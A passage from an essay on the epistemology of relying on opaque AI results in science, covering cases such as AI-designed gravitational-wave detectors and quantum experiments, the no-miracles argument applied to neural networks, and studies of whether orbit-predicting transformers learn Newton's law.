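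The word "exceptional" is hard to apply because most serious diseases kill people every year, and faster research on almost any of them could save many lives. If governments read the condition broadly, the exception will cover much of medicine, but if they read it narrowly, the rule will slow research that could help patients with common diseases.

The delay might be much shorter than two years, because the ordinary test already lets AI propose candidates and check results. But Heidari and Mohseni admit that some cost remains, since money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. They think their three reasons justify this cost. Whether they're right depends on how much those reasons are worth, which is also the subject of two other objections.

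### Dependence and forgetting

Scientists have always depended on things they don't understand. As Koskinen reconstructs the usual view, a scientist may rely on an instrument she doesn't understand as long as someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust. Heidari and Mohseni use the same idea to distinguish human experts from the oracle. When a physicist relies on a chemist, someone in the community understands the chemistry, and others can question that person. Heidari and Mohseni grant that Ortmann may be right that established reliability is enough for knowledge, but insist that science also aims at understanding.

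Whether the missing expert matters depends on the question. A doctor who only wants to know whether K works in patients like those in the trial can ask the people who ran it. If she wants to give K to children and the trial included only adults, she needs either someone who knows how K works or another trial.

An AI system might also be able to answer her, which raises the question of why it shouldn't count as a member of the scientific community. Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding that only a machine has doesn't serve the aim they describe, because no human has it. This is true by their definition, but someone who asks why the understanding has to be human will want a further reason.

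People also often lose understanding without disastrous results. Few physicists could derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people stopped doing such tasks, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers and teachers. People also still had to judge the results of earlier tools, while AI can do the whole job, including the checking.

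The point about checking is the better one. If the same system produces a result and approves it, nobody outside the system may notice a mistake. But that process lacks an independent check, and an experiment can provide one even if nobody can explain the result. Understanding matters when the check fails and somebody has to find out why.

### What remains if AI is reliable

Heidari and Mohseni concede that the usefulness of understanding would matter less if people had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue human ends, and could verify that they had. They think understanding would still be just as valuable in itself and just as important to self-government.

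The concession requires people to know that AI is reliable. If a system is reliable but nobody can show that it is, people have the same reasons for caution as before. Suppose society uses 1,000 unexplained results, each with a 1 percent chance every year of failing unexpectedly, and experts who understand a result can prevent 100 deaths when it fails. Understanding then saves about 1,000 lives a year. If people establish that the chance of failure is only 0.01 percent, the figure falls to 10 lives, and the money spent on understanding the results might well save more people elsewhere.

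The argument from self-government is stronger, but it supports only part of the conclusion. Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing research questions to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction couldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. This is persuasive however accurate the AI is. But it is a reason for people to decide what to pursue, which they can often do without understanding mechanisms. Voters can choose between spending on kidney disease and spending on malaria if they know what each choice would probably achieve. They do need an independent way to check what an AI tells them about the options, at least until they have established that its advice is honest and complete.

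AI-derived results do not reduce the value of understanding in itself. Learning why stars shine is worthwhile even if a machine has already found the answer. That value is a good reason to fund science, much as people fund music, but a poor reason to make patients wait for a drug until someone can explain how it works.

Even if an AI system is reliable, people also have a practical reason to understand the science themselves, because the system could become unavailable. Its owner may go out of business or cut off access, or a war may destroy the data centres that run it. Unlike the risk of unexpected errors, this risk doesn't shrink as the answers get better, and it may grow as people come to depend on them. To guard against it, each field would need enough people who could restart the work without AI, which is a much smaller task than explaining every result.

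## The view that an unexplained output is a lead to be tested

People who hold the third view treat an AI system's unexplained answer as a suggestion and rely on it only after it has passed a test that doesn't depend on the system. Until then nobody has to believe the answer, so it hardly matters whether anyone can explain it. This lets them mostly avoid the disagreement between reliabilists and their opponents about how much an unexplained answer is worth.

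### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone arrives at an idea from the reasons for accepting it. Hans Reichenbach drew this distinction in 1938, and Karl Popper later relied on it. The context of discovery includes everything that leads a scientist to a hypothesis, even hunches and accidents, while the context of justification includes the evidence and arguments for it. Suppose one chemist chose K, the invented kidney drug, after years of studying scars, and another chose it because it came first in an alphabetical list. The same clinical trial would seem to support K equally well in both cases.

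*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. Duede agrees that opacity is a serious problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding. But a network can also point scientists towards a hypothesis that they then establish in some other way. Duede argues that opacity does no harm there, because the case for the hypothesis doesn't depend on how the network works. A good score on test data is enough to justify working on a lead for a few months.

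One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot has geometric properties, such as the volume of the space around it, and algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. In work published in 2021, researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so there probably was a connection. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's errors and found that three numbers mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. After finding knots that broke their first guess, they revised it and proved that every knot J in a large class satisfies

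|2σ(J) − slope(J)| ≤ c · vol(J) · inj(J)^−3

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a fixed number. The slope therefore determines the signature to within a margin that depends on the knot's geometry. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's success had been a fluke.

One could object that measuring the influence of each input was already a partial explanation of the network. Duede replies that the researchers could have found the same three inputs by trying different combinations, so the measurement only saved computing time. This answers the objection as far as the theorem's justification goes, but the example also suggests that networks provide better leads when people can find out which inputs the networks rely on. The mathematicians learned from the 78 percent score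 that there was something to find, and identifying the three inputs narrowed their search.

Duede's other example needed no such step. In 2018, geophysicists divided the Earth's surface into 5-kilometre tiles and trained a network to predict which tiles would have aftershocks in the year after a large earthquake. The network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory scored 0.583, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers compared the network's maps with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede considers the revised theory justified in the ordinary way, because it fits physical principles, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

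The improved predictions are more important than the match between the three quantities and the network's maps. The researchers picked the quantities because they matched, so the match isn't independent evidence for them. If the network had learned a quirk of the earthquake records, the new theory could reflect that quirk too. The best test would use earthquakes that were not in the network's training data.

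### Detector designs found by search

Leads in experimental physics can be expensive to test. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them in 2015, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and recombines it. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters the recombined light.

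*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari 2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. With one laser, two light detectors and just four mirrors or beam splitters, there are about 3,000 possible layouts. With ten mirrors or beam splitters there are more than 100 million, too many to try one by one. The researchers instead described a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors, and let a program vary every setting. Setting a mirror to let all the light through effectively removes it, so changing the settings also changes the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. With the right settings, a grid can reproduce Voyager, a human design for a next-generation LIGO.

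The program, Urania, started from a pool of thousands of settings and ran 1,000 optimisations at a time, each adjusting the settings in whatever direction improved the score. Better designs replaced worse ones, and a separate routine removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. The optimisation method was standard, so the process was much less opaque than a trained neural network, but at first nobody could say why the winning layouts worked.

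The score came from Finesse, a program that simulates detectors using known physics. For each design, it calculated how faint a wave the detector could pick up at 100 frequencies in the target range, given quantum and laser noise. Designs lost points if they sent too much light through a mirror or onto the light detector. When the researchers used fewer frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and nowhere else. The main score left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths, so they had to optimise those designs again with a minimum length of 5 metres.

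The researchers also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that any advantage the new designs still had must come from their layout. They collected 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

| Target | Frequencies | Compared with tuned Voyager | Compared with original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
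| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron stars after a merger | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The gains were smaller when averaged across each design's whole range. The best supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best neutron-star design was 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect sources 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 (4.1^3) times the volume of space. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's group, gives a lower figure of about 50.

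### Which designs people understand, and which they have built

Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the best designs by hand until they could explain them. The general-use design feeds its arms with two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser, and filters the outgoing light through a three-kilometre cavity to reduce quantum noise. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes what seems to be the same design. The team took months to understand that design, which probably uses principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

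The neutron-star design was the least intuitive. The researchers accepted half the sensitivity to get a version they could explain, which cut the volume of space it could observe to an eighth. Many of the techniques in the other designs are still "completely alien" to them, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, so for now the designs are very promising leads. Caltech Experimental Gravity suggests that a tabletop prototype could test the main physics of one, and notes that some beam splitters would need reflectivities accurate to about 0.1 percent.

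Smaller experiments have gone further. Krenn began this work as a student, when his group in Vienna couldn't find a layout for a quantum experiment. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* recounts that he left a search program running overnight and found a proposed layout the next morning. A later program, PyTheus, searched for a way to entangle two photons that had never met, so that they would share a single quantum state. Physicists had known one way to do this since the early 1990s, but PyTheus found a simpler layout that looked nothing like it. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he had been sure it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that the layout should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

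This case gives the third view its strongest support. Krenn distrusted the design, but that did not affect the result. The measurements would have shown that the Nanjing layout worked even if nobody had understood it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that laboratories have carried out many experiments designed by Krenn's programs, although people usually need weeks to understand a design.

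### How far the source matters

The source of a lead matters because most tests give some wrong results. In the earlier example, one in ten of the molecules that the network recommended slowed scarring, compared with one in a thousand picked at random. Suppose a laboratory test passes every molecule that works but also 5 percent of those that don't. Of 1,000 recommended molecules, 100 work and pass, and so do 45 of the 900 that don't work, so about 69 percent of those that pass actually work. Of 1,000 random molecules, one works and passes, and about 50 that don't work also pass, so the figure is only about 2 percent.

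The two chemists who chose K in different ways were therefore in slightly different positions, because a drug that tests positive is more likely to work if it came from a good source. A chemist who knows nothing about the source can make up for it with more tests, so strict testing can replace trust in the AI, though it is more expensive. If the random molecules have to pass three independent tests of this kind, about 89 percent of those that pass will work.

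Searches also make a test's rare mistakes more important. Suppose a simulator badly overrates one layout in 100,000. A physicist who tries ten layouts will almost certainly not try one of these, but a program that tries ten million will try about a hundred, and they will tend to rank highest. Urania's overly narrow designs were a mistake of this kind. The last test should therefore be one that the search could not exploit, preferably a physical experiment.

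The need for checks is more pressing when designs are scored with faster, approximate models. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) uses neural networks in place of the slow simulator during the search. This is sensible as long as someone checks the best designs with the full simulator afterwards. Otherwise, researchers would be checking one unexplained output against another. In *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026), an AI agent takes a similar approach to particle-physics experiments, trying designs on fast, rough models before moving to full simulations as its budget allows.

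An agent may also run the tests itself. *QuOptLab* (2026) describes one that works in a simulated optics laboratory, where it changes an experiment, measures the effect and uses the result to plan its next change. In a real laboratory, people who used such an agent's leads without trusting the agent would need their own access to the measurements.

### Results that nobody tests

The third view is much less useful when nobody will test each result. Biologists have AI-predicted shapes for millions of proteins and use many of them without measuring the real ones. A laboratory that could check 1,000 shapes a year would take 1,000 years to check a million. Duede himself says that scientists treat protein-folding outputs as findings, and that his defence of opacity doesn't apply to outputs used this way.

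A defender could say that a predicted shape is usually a step towards something that people will test, such as a drug designed to fit the protein. This is true of many uses, but a biologist might instead count how often some feature appears in a million predicted shapes and publish the total. She should check a random sample of the shapes, but she would still be relying on a track record for the rest, so for results used in bulk the third view becomes the same as the first.

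Sometimes a test costs more than it saves. Suppose a network predicts which solvent will dissolve a compound and is wrong 5 percent of the time. If a wrong prediction wastes $100 of materials and a test costs $500, skipping the test costs an average of $5 per prediction, far less than testing.

Other tests come too late to guide the decision. An aftershock forecast can't be fully tested until the aftershocks happen, and by then a town has either evacuated or stayed. LIGO's builders started construction in 1994 and detected their first wave in 2015, so whoever funds a new detector design will also have to decide long before it can be fully tested. A prototype would help, and so would an explanation. If physicists know that the extra sensitivity comes from light pushing on a small mirror, they can calculate the effect without Finesse and test it on a laboratory bench.

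### What people may do with a lead

On this view, scientists who are only choosing what to test can take suggestions from any source, including a system that nobody understands or trusts. They only need to know whether enough of the source's leads succeed to make testing them worthwhile.

On this view, people must wait to act until the particular result has passed a test, which for K means clinical trials. If waiting would cause harm, as with the aftershock forecast, they must either rely on the system's record or ignore a warning that may well be right. They have no basis for choosing between the two if an untested output is only a reason to investigate.

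Researchers building on a result may use only what the test established. A trial showing that a drug helps patients doesn't test an AI-generated explanation of which enzyme the drug blocks, so anyone who wants to use that explanation still has to test it.

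## Whether predictive success shows that a model is right about the world

Scientific realists take a theory's successful predictions as evidence that it is roughly true, so they would often accept its explanation without a separate test. If that inference is good, it may also apply to AI models. AlphaFold2's accurate predictions would then be evidence that the network has captured something about real proteins, even if nobody can say what.

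### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, restate this "no-miracles argument" in terms of probability. For a single theory, it goes like this:

1. If the theory is approximately true, it will probably predict successfully.
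2. If the theory is not approximately true, it probably won't.
3. Therefore, if the theory predicts successfully, it is probably approximately true.

Predictive success doesn't show that a theory is true, because false theories sometimes succeed too and may far outnumber true ones. Suppose one theory in a hundred is true, and that 90 percent of true theories and 10 percent of false ones succeed. Of 1,000 theories, 9 of the 10 true ones succeed, but so do 99 of the 990 false ones. Only about 8 percent of the successful theories are true.

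Rowbottom and colleagues favour a repair by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, who also use the share of a field's theories that succeed, so nobody has to guess how many are true. Suppose 300 of 1,000 theories succeed. With the same two success rates, 90 percent for true theories and 10 percent for false ones, 250 of the theories must be true, because 0.9 × 250 + 0.1 × 750 = 300. Of the 300 successful theories, 225 are true, or 75 percent.

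But the answer depends heavily on how often false theories succeed. If they succeed 25 percent of the time instead of 10, only about 77 of the 1,000 theories are true, and the share of successful theories that are true drops to 23 percent. Historians can't easily measure this rate, because they would first need to know which theories are false. Much of the criticism of the no-miracles argument amounts to the claim that the rate is higher than realists assume.

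### False theories, selection and missing alternatives

Larry Laudan, in his 1981 criticism, listed about a dozen theories that scientists had considered successful and later rejected. They included the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light is a vibration in the ether, an invisible substance that fills all space. Some of these rejected theories had made surprising predictions. In 1818, when Augustin Fresnel presented his theory that light is a wave in the ether, Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

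Realists usually reply that the successful part of the theory survived. Fresnel's prediction came from the mathematics of waves, which physicists still use, and depended little on the ether. This is a good reply in Fresnel's case, but people could separate the mathematics from the ether with confidence only after a better theory had arrived. Fresnel's contemporaries found it hard to imagine a wave with nothing to carry it. Because Laudan picked the examples on his list, it shows that false theories can succeed, but not how often they do.

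Bas van Fraassen argues that we can explain the success of science without assuming that its theories are true. On his view, constructive empiricism, science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, and accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about observable things. A scientist can use the theory of electrons without believing in electrons, much as physicists agree on the predictions of quantum theory but disagree about what it implies exists. Van Fraassen explains the success of current theories through selection. They predict well because scientists dropped the ones that didn't, just as mice run from cats because the mice that didn't run left few descendants.

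Rowbottom and colleagues answer with an analogy from Jarrett Leplin. Strict qualifying rounds explain why the players in a Wimbledon final are all good, but a particular finalist is good because of something like her technique or fitness. Selection also has trouble explaining new successes. If scientists kept a theory because it fitted old data, that alone is no reason to expect it to fit new data. Van Fraassen can reply that the theory is right about everything observable, including future data, but a realist will object that this only redescribes the success. Van Fraassen's point about selection is still a good warning about old successes. If people adjust a theory until it fits the data, much as developers train neural networks, it will fit whether or not it is true.

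Kyle Stanford's objection, developed in a 2006 book, is about theories nobody has thought of. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford argues that it often wasn't. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Later biologists adopted that idea, which also accounted for Darwin's evidence. If scientists regularly miss good alternatives, then beating every known rival is weaker evidence of truth than it seems.

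### Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's theory of gravity led the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier to two new planets, only one of which exists.

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from its calculated path, even after they allowed for the pull of the other known planets. Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was correct and that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus. He had to work out the planet from the disturbance it caused, the reverse of the usual calculation. Historians disagree on whether the problem had eight or twelve unknowns. He simplified it by assuming that there was only one unseen planet, that it moved in the same plane as the Earth, and that its orbit was about twice as wide as that of Uranus. The last assumption came from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the distances of the planets. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched for the planet with a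 telescope in Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of Le Verrier's prediction.

Le Verrier's successful prediction of Neptune was partly luck. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but he had calculated 36 times, and his estimate of its mass was roughly double the true value. The Titius–Bode law, which had helped him find the planet, was badly wrong about its distance. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that a success like this supports the overall accuracy of everything that went into the prediction, but not each part separately.

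Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. Their pull accounts for about 530 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier reported that another 38 arcseconds per century were unexplained, and later astronomers raised this to 43. He again assumed that Newton was right, and proposed that one or more unseen bodies orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, said he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person and believed him, and astronomers began to call the planet Vulcan. They looked for it during solar eclipses for decades. A few reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings.

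In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the leftover motion with his new theory of gravity, general relativity. On that theory, an orbit turns by an extra

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians on each trip around the Sun. G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius (half its longest diameter), and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.104 arcseconds per trip. Mercury goes around 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, with nothing left for Vulcan to explain.

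Both times, Le Verrier reasoned that Newton's law held and the known bodies didn't account for the orbit, so there must be an unknown body. Newton's theory had a better record in 1859 than in 1846, because astronomers had used it to find Neptune in the meantime. Anyone who went by the theory's success alone should have been more confident about Vulcan than about Neptune. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart only by further observation.

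Realists can fairly say that Newton's theory was approximately true, since it accounted for over 90 percent of the movement of Mercury's orbit. But although its numbers were close, it was wrong about what gravity is. It described a force acting across empty space, where Einstein's theory describes curved space and time. Newton's theory was accurate enough for nearly every calculation, yet it led some astronomers to believe in Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

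### The argument for AI

Rowbottom and colleagues think that anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for theories should also accept it for AI. They see three obstacles. First, a neural network contains no sentences, so it is odd to call it true. They suggest talking about accuracy instead, since a map can be accurate without being a sentence. Second, some philosophers hold that a thing represents another only if somebody intends it to. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that on the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, brains represent things without anyone intending it, and that networks could do the same. Third, nobody can point to a theory inside a network. But Le Verrier didn't succeed with a theory alone either. He also needed data, a simplified model of the solar system and several approximations.

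The AI version then has the same form as the repaired original. An AI system will probably succeed if it accurately represents the things it makes predictions about, and probably won't if it doesn't. So, given how often AI systems in the field succeed, a successful one probably represents those things accurately. Rowbottom and colleagues don't claim that either argument is sound. They allow that a critic of realism could reject the original argument because the AI version seems absurd.

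Rowbottom and colleagues apply the argument to AlphaFold2. In the CASP contest, its median error for the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of most atoms, while the runner-up's was 2.8 ångströms. The researchers argue that training explains how the network became this accurate but not why it works in its present state, since an identical network that had popped into existence without training would predict just as well.

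This is a fair answer to the selection objection, but it is unclear what the network is supposed to represent. If it represents the shapes of proteins, saying that it does so accurately adds little to saying that it predicts them accurately. The claim that it represents the physical process of folding is much more interesting, but the evidence for it is weaker. AlphaFold2 draws on related proteins and known structures, so it might do well by learning which sequences go with which shapes. Rowbottom and colleagues themselves say that what a system has learned to represent is not always obvious.

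Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models can succeed without resembling the things they are about. She treats them as highly idealised toy models, which are so simplified that they barely resemble the real thing. In the simplest model of a gas, for example, the molecules are points that take up no space and don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the model predicts the pressure of air in a tyre quite well. Duede (2023) similarly concludes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that deep-learning models do represent their targets but are best understood as highly idealised.

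If Sullivan is right, a model's predictive success is weak evidence that it resembles the world. But the comparison with toy models is limited, because nobody has a list of the simplifications in an opaque network. Physicists know that the simple gas model works because the molecules in a thin gas are far apart, so they also know that it will fail for a gas about to turn into liquid. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* takes the stricter position that ordinary deep networks don't meet the conditions for scientific representation at all, but that networks whose design comes from theory can.

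### A network that predicts orbits

Philosophers can't settle by argument alone how often a network predicts well without learning the right structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested one case where they knew the right structure because they had built it into the data.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a star according to Newton's laws, and recorded a sequence of 1,000 positions for each system. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position in a sequence. It never received masses, speeds or forces. Its predictions on new solar systems were excellent. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times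 smaller.

Networks with different inner workings could make the same good predictions, so Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised from a few examples of something new. Someone who knows Newton's laws needs very few. The researchers made 100 small datasets, in which the quantity to predict was always a simple function of a planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity, and fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on each one. A network that relied on those quantities should have treated planets in similar states alike, but this network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

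The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 percent of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the magnitude of the force in a larger collection of solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula, to find the law its predictions followed. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems.

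| Sample | Law recovered from the network's answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. The search was not at fault, because the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one law.

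They also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025. They gave the models the positions in five solar systems, with about 2 percent of the forces filled in, but didn't say that the filled-in numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, but the test was small and much stronger models have come out since.

### Did the test damage the network?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and attributed the bad result to the fine-tuning. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to estimate the force. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force (1 would be perfect). A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already done part of the calculation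 from positions to forces. After fine-tuning of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the first probe's correlation was 0.05.

They suggest that the cause was the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered stars of many masses. Fine-tuning weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance, and without a good record of distance, a network can't express a law that depends on it. In a separate simulation of exploding stars, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Before fine-tuning, the network predicted badly and the probe found almost nothing, but afterward the correlation was 0.71. Further training can apparently hide what a network has learned or teach it something new.

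This is a serious criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that the network had Newton's law. The probe's forces were off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted was 1/r² plus a leftover term. More importantly, a probe shows that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had given this as a reason for testing behaviour instead. Both results could be correct, since the network may contain an approximation of the force but fail to use it when learning a new task.

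Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a different problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it represented space only roughly, which makes a law about distance hard to learn. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many earlier positions a network was given.

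When it could see 100 positions, the network worked like Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly, but the force less well. When the network could see only two positions, this was reversed, and the probe recovered the force almost perfectly. The reason is fairly simple. For a short time step Δt,

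next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

Two positions are too few to fix an ellipse when the only information is where they are, but they are enough to continue the orbit if the network can calculate the acceleration, and gravity determines the acceleration. (The star had the same mass in all these simulations.)

The network that fitted ellipses predicted better because it could average out noise over a hundred positions, while the one that calculated forces had only two. Someone who chose between them by accuracy on ordinary orbits would have picked the one without the deeper law. This is a problem for the no-miracles argument, at least if its conclusion is meant to be about causes. But planets in these simulations do move in ellipses, so the more accurate network was right about the shape of the orbits.

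### Why it matters which structure a model has

If astronomers only want to predict more planets of the same kind, either network will do. But if a second star passes close to the planet, a network that calculates forces can add the new star's pull, while one that continues ellipses will predict another ellipse and get the planet's position wrong. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes a similar point about the original experiment, that a network like this could predict points of light in the sky but couldn't send a rocket to the moon.

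The dispute about realism matters in practice because there is some reason to expect a model to work on cases unlike those in its record if it has captured the structure that produces the data, but not if it has captured only a pattern that holds in familiar cases. People who use a model only to choose what to test, or who keep strictly to its tested range, can mostly ignore the question. Even a model with the right structure can fail on new cases. Newton's theory of gravity was good enough to find Neptune and send rockets to the moon, but it failed to fully explain Mercury's orbit.

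### What would settle it

The most useful evidence about a particular model comes from cases where the real structure and the likely shortcuts lead to different predictions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, built such cases for models that generate video. They further trained six existing models on 5,206 videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. A real pendulum takes about 7 percent longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees, whereas in the simplified theory for small swings the time stays constant. Most swings in the training videos were small, so this effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the motion, by one measure. Five of the six models still reproduced it when given two seconds of earlier motion to start from.

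To check whether these models were just copying the rhythm of the clip, the researchers replaced it with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but had the wrong period for its width. The models mostly returned to the correct period. However, only one of the six reliably reproduced the effect from a single still image. One model that had done very well on ordinary videos left the lamp motionless in mid-air at 60 degrees. A model that has learned the law can therefore still fail a test because it has misjudged the starting conditions.

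Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same videos. On ordinary cases, these had about half the error of the best of the other six models, and when given two seconds of earlier motion, they also reproduced the longer swings. But when the researchers hung three objects in the scene, both models merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had always been in the training videos. The other six kept the objects apart, so the models that scored best on familiar cases again did worst on an unfamiliar one.

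Researchers could also test whether a network uses force by changing the internal quantity that seems to represent it. If they increased that quantity and the predicted orbit bent as Newton's law requires, this would be much better evidence than a probe provides. It is harder to say whether such methods can recover an explanation from a large model.

Assessing the no-miracles argument in general requires knowing how often models without the right structure still predict well, which is not yet known. Researchers could estimate this using simulated worlds, where they know the true laws. They could train several hundred networks on many such worlds, keep the ones that predict well, and count how many pass tests like those of Li and colleagues. A pass rate of 90 percent would make predictive success good evidence of the right structure, at least for similar networks and problems, while a rate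 of 20 percent would make it poor evidence. Experiments so far have tested only a handful of networks, far too few for an estimate.

Even a large count wouldn't fully answer Stanford. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify the structure their test looks for, and Liu and colleagues say the same about probes. This is easy for orbits and pendulums. But when AI predicts something that nobody has a correct theory of, researchers can check a model only against structures they have thought of, and a model that fails every check may still have learned a structure that they haven't thought of.

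## Whether quantum physics is a precedent

Physicists have relied on quantum theory for a century without agreeing on what it describes. Engineers use it to design computer chips and medical scanners, and it has passed some of the most precise tests in science. People who want to use an AI model that predicts well but that nobody can explain could fairly ask why they should be held to a stricter standard than physicists.

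### The rules of quantum theory

Werner Heisenberg worked out the first version of quantum mechanics in 1925. He gave up trying to describe where an electron is inside an atom and looked only for relations between things physicists could observe, such as the colours of light that atoms give off. The next year Erwin Schrödinger found an equation for the *wavefunction*, a mathematical description of the state of a particle or a larger system. Max Born then supplied the rule that connects the wavefunction to experiments. The wavefunction assigns a number, the amplitude, to each possible result of a measurement, and the probability of that result is the square of the amplitude's size.

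Spin is the simplest example. It makes an electron behave like a tiny magnet, and measuring it along any axis gives one of only two results, up or down. Suppose a physicist prepares an electron whose spin is certain to be up along a vertical axis, and then measures it along an axis tilted by an angle θ. The amplitude for getting up again is cos(θ/2), so Born's rule gives

P(up) = cos²(θ/2)

At 60 degrees the amplitude is cos 30°, or about 0.866, and its square is 0.75. Of 1,000 electrons prepared this way, about 750 will come out up and 250 down. The theory provides no way to predict which ones will come out up.

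A physicist can do this calculation without deciding what an amplitude is. One physicist may think it describes a real wave, and another may think it only summarises what she knows about the electron, but both will get 75 percent.

### Bohr and Einstein

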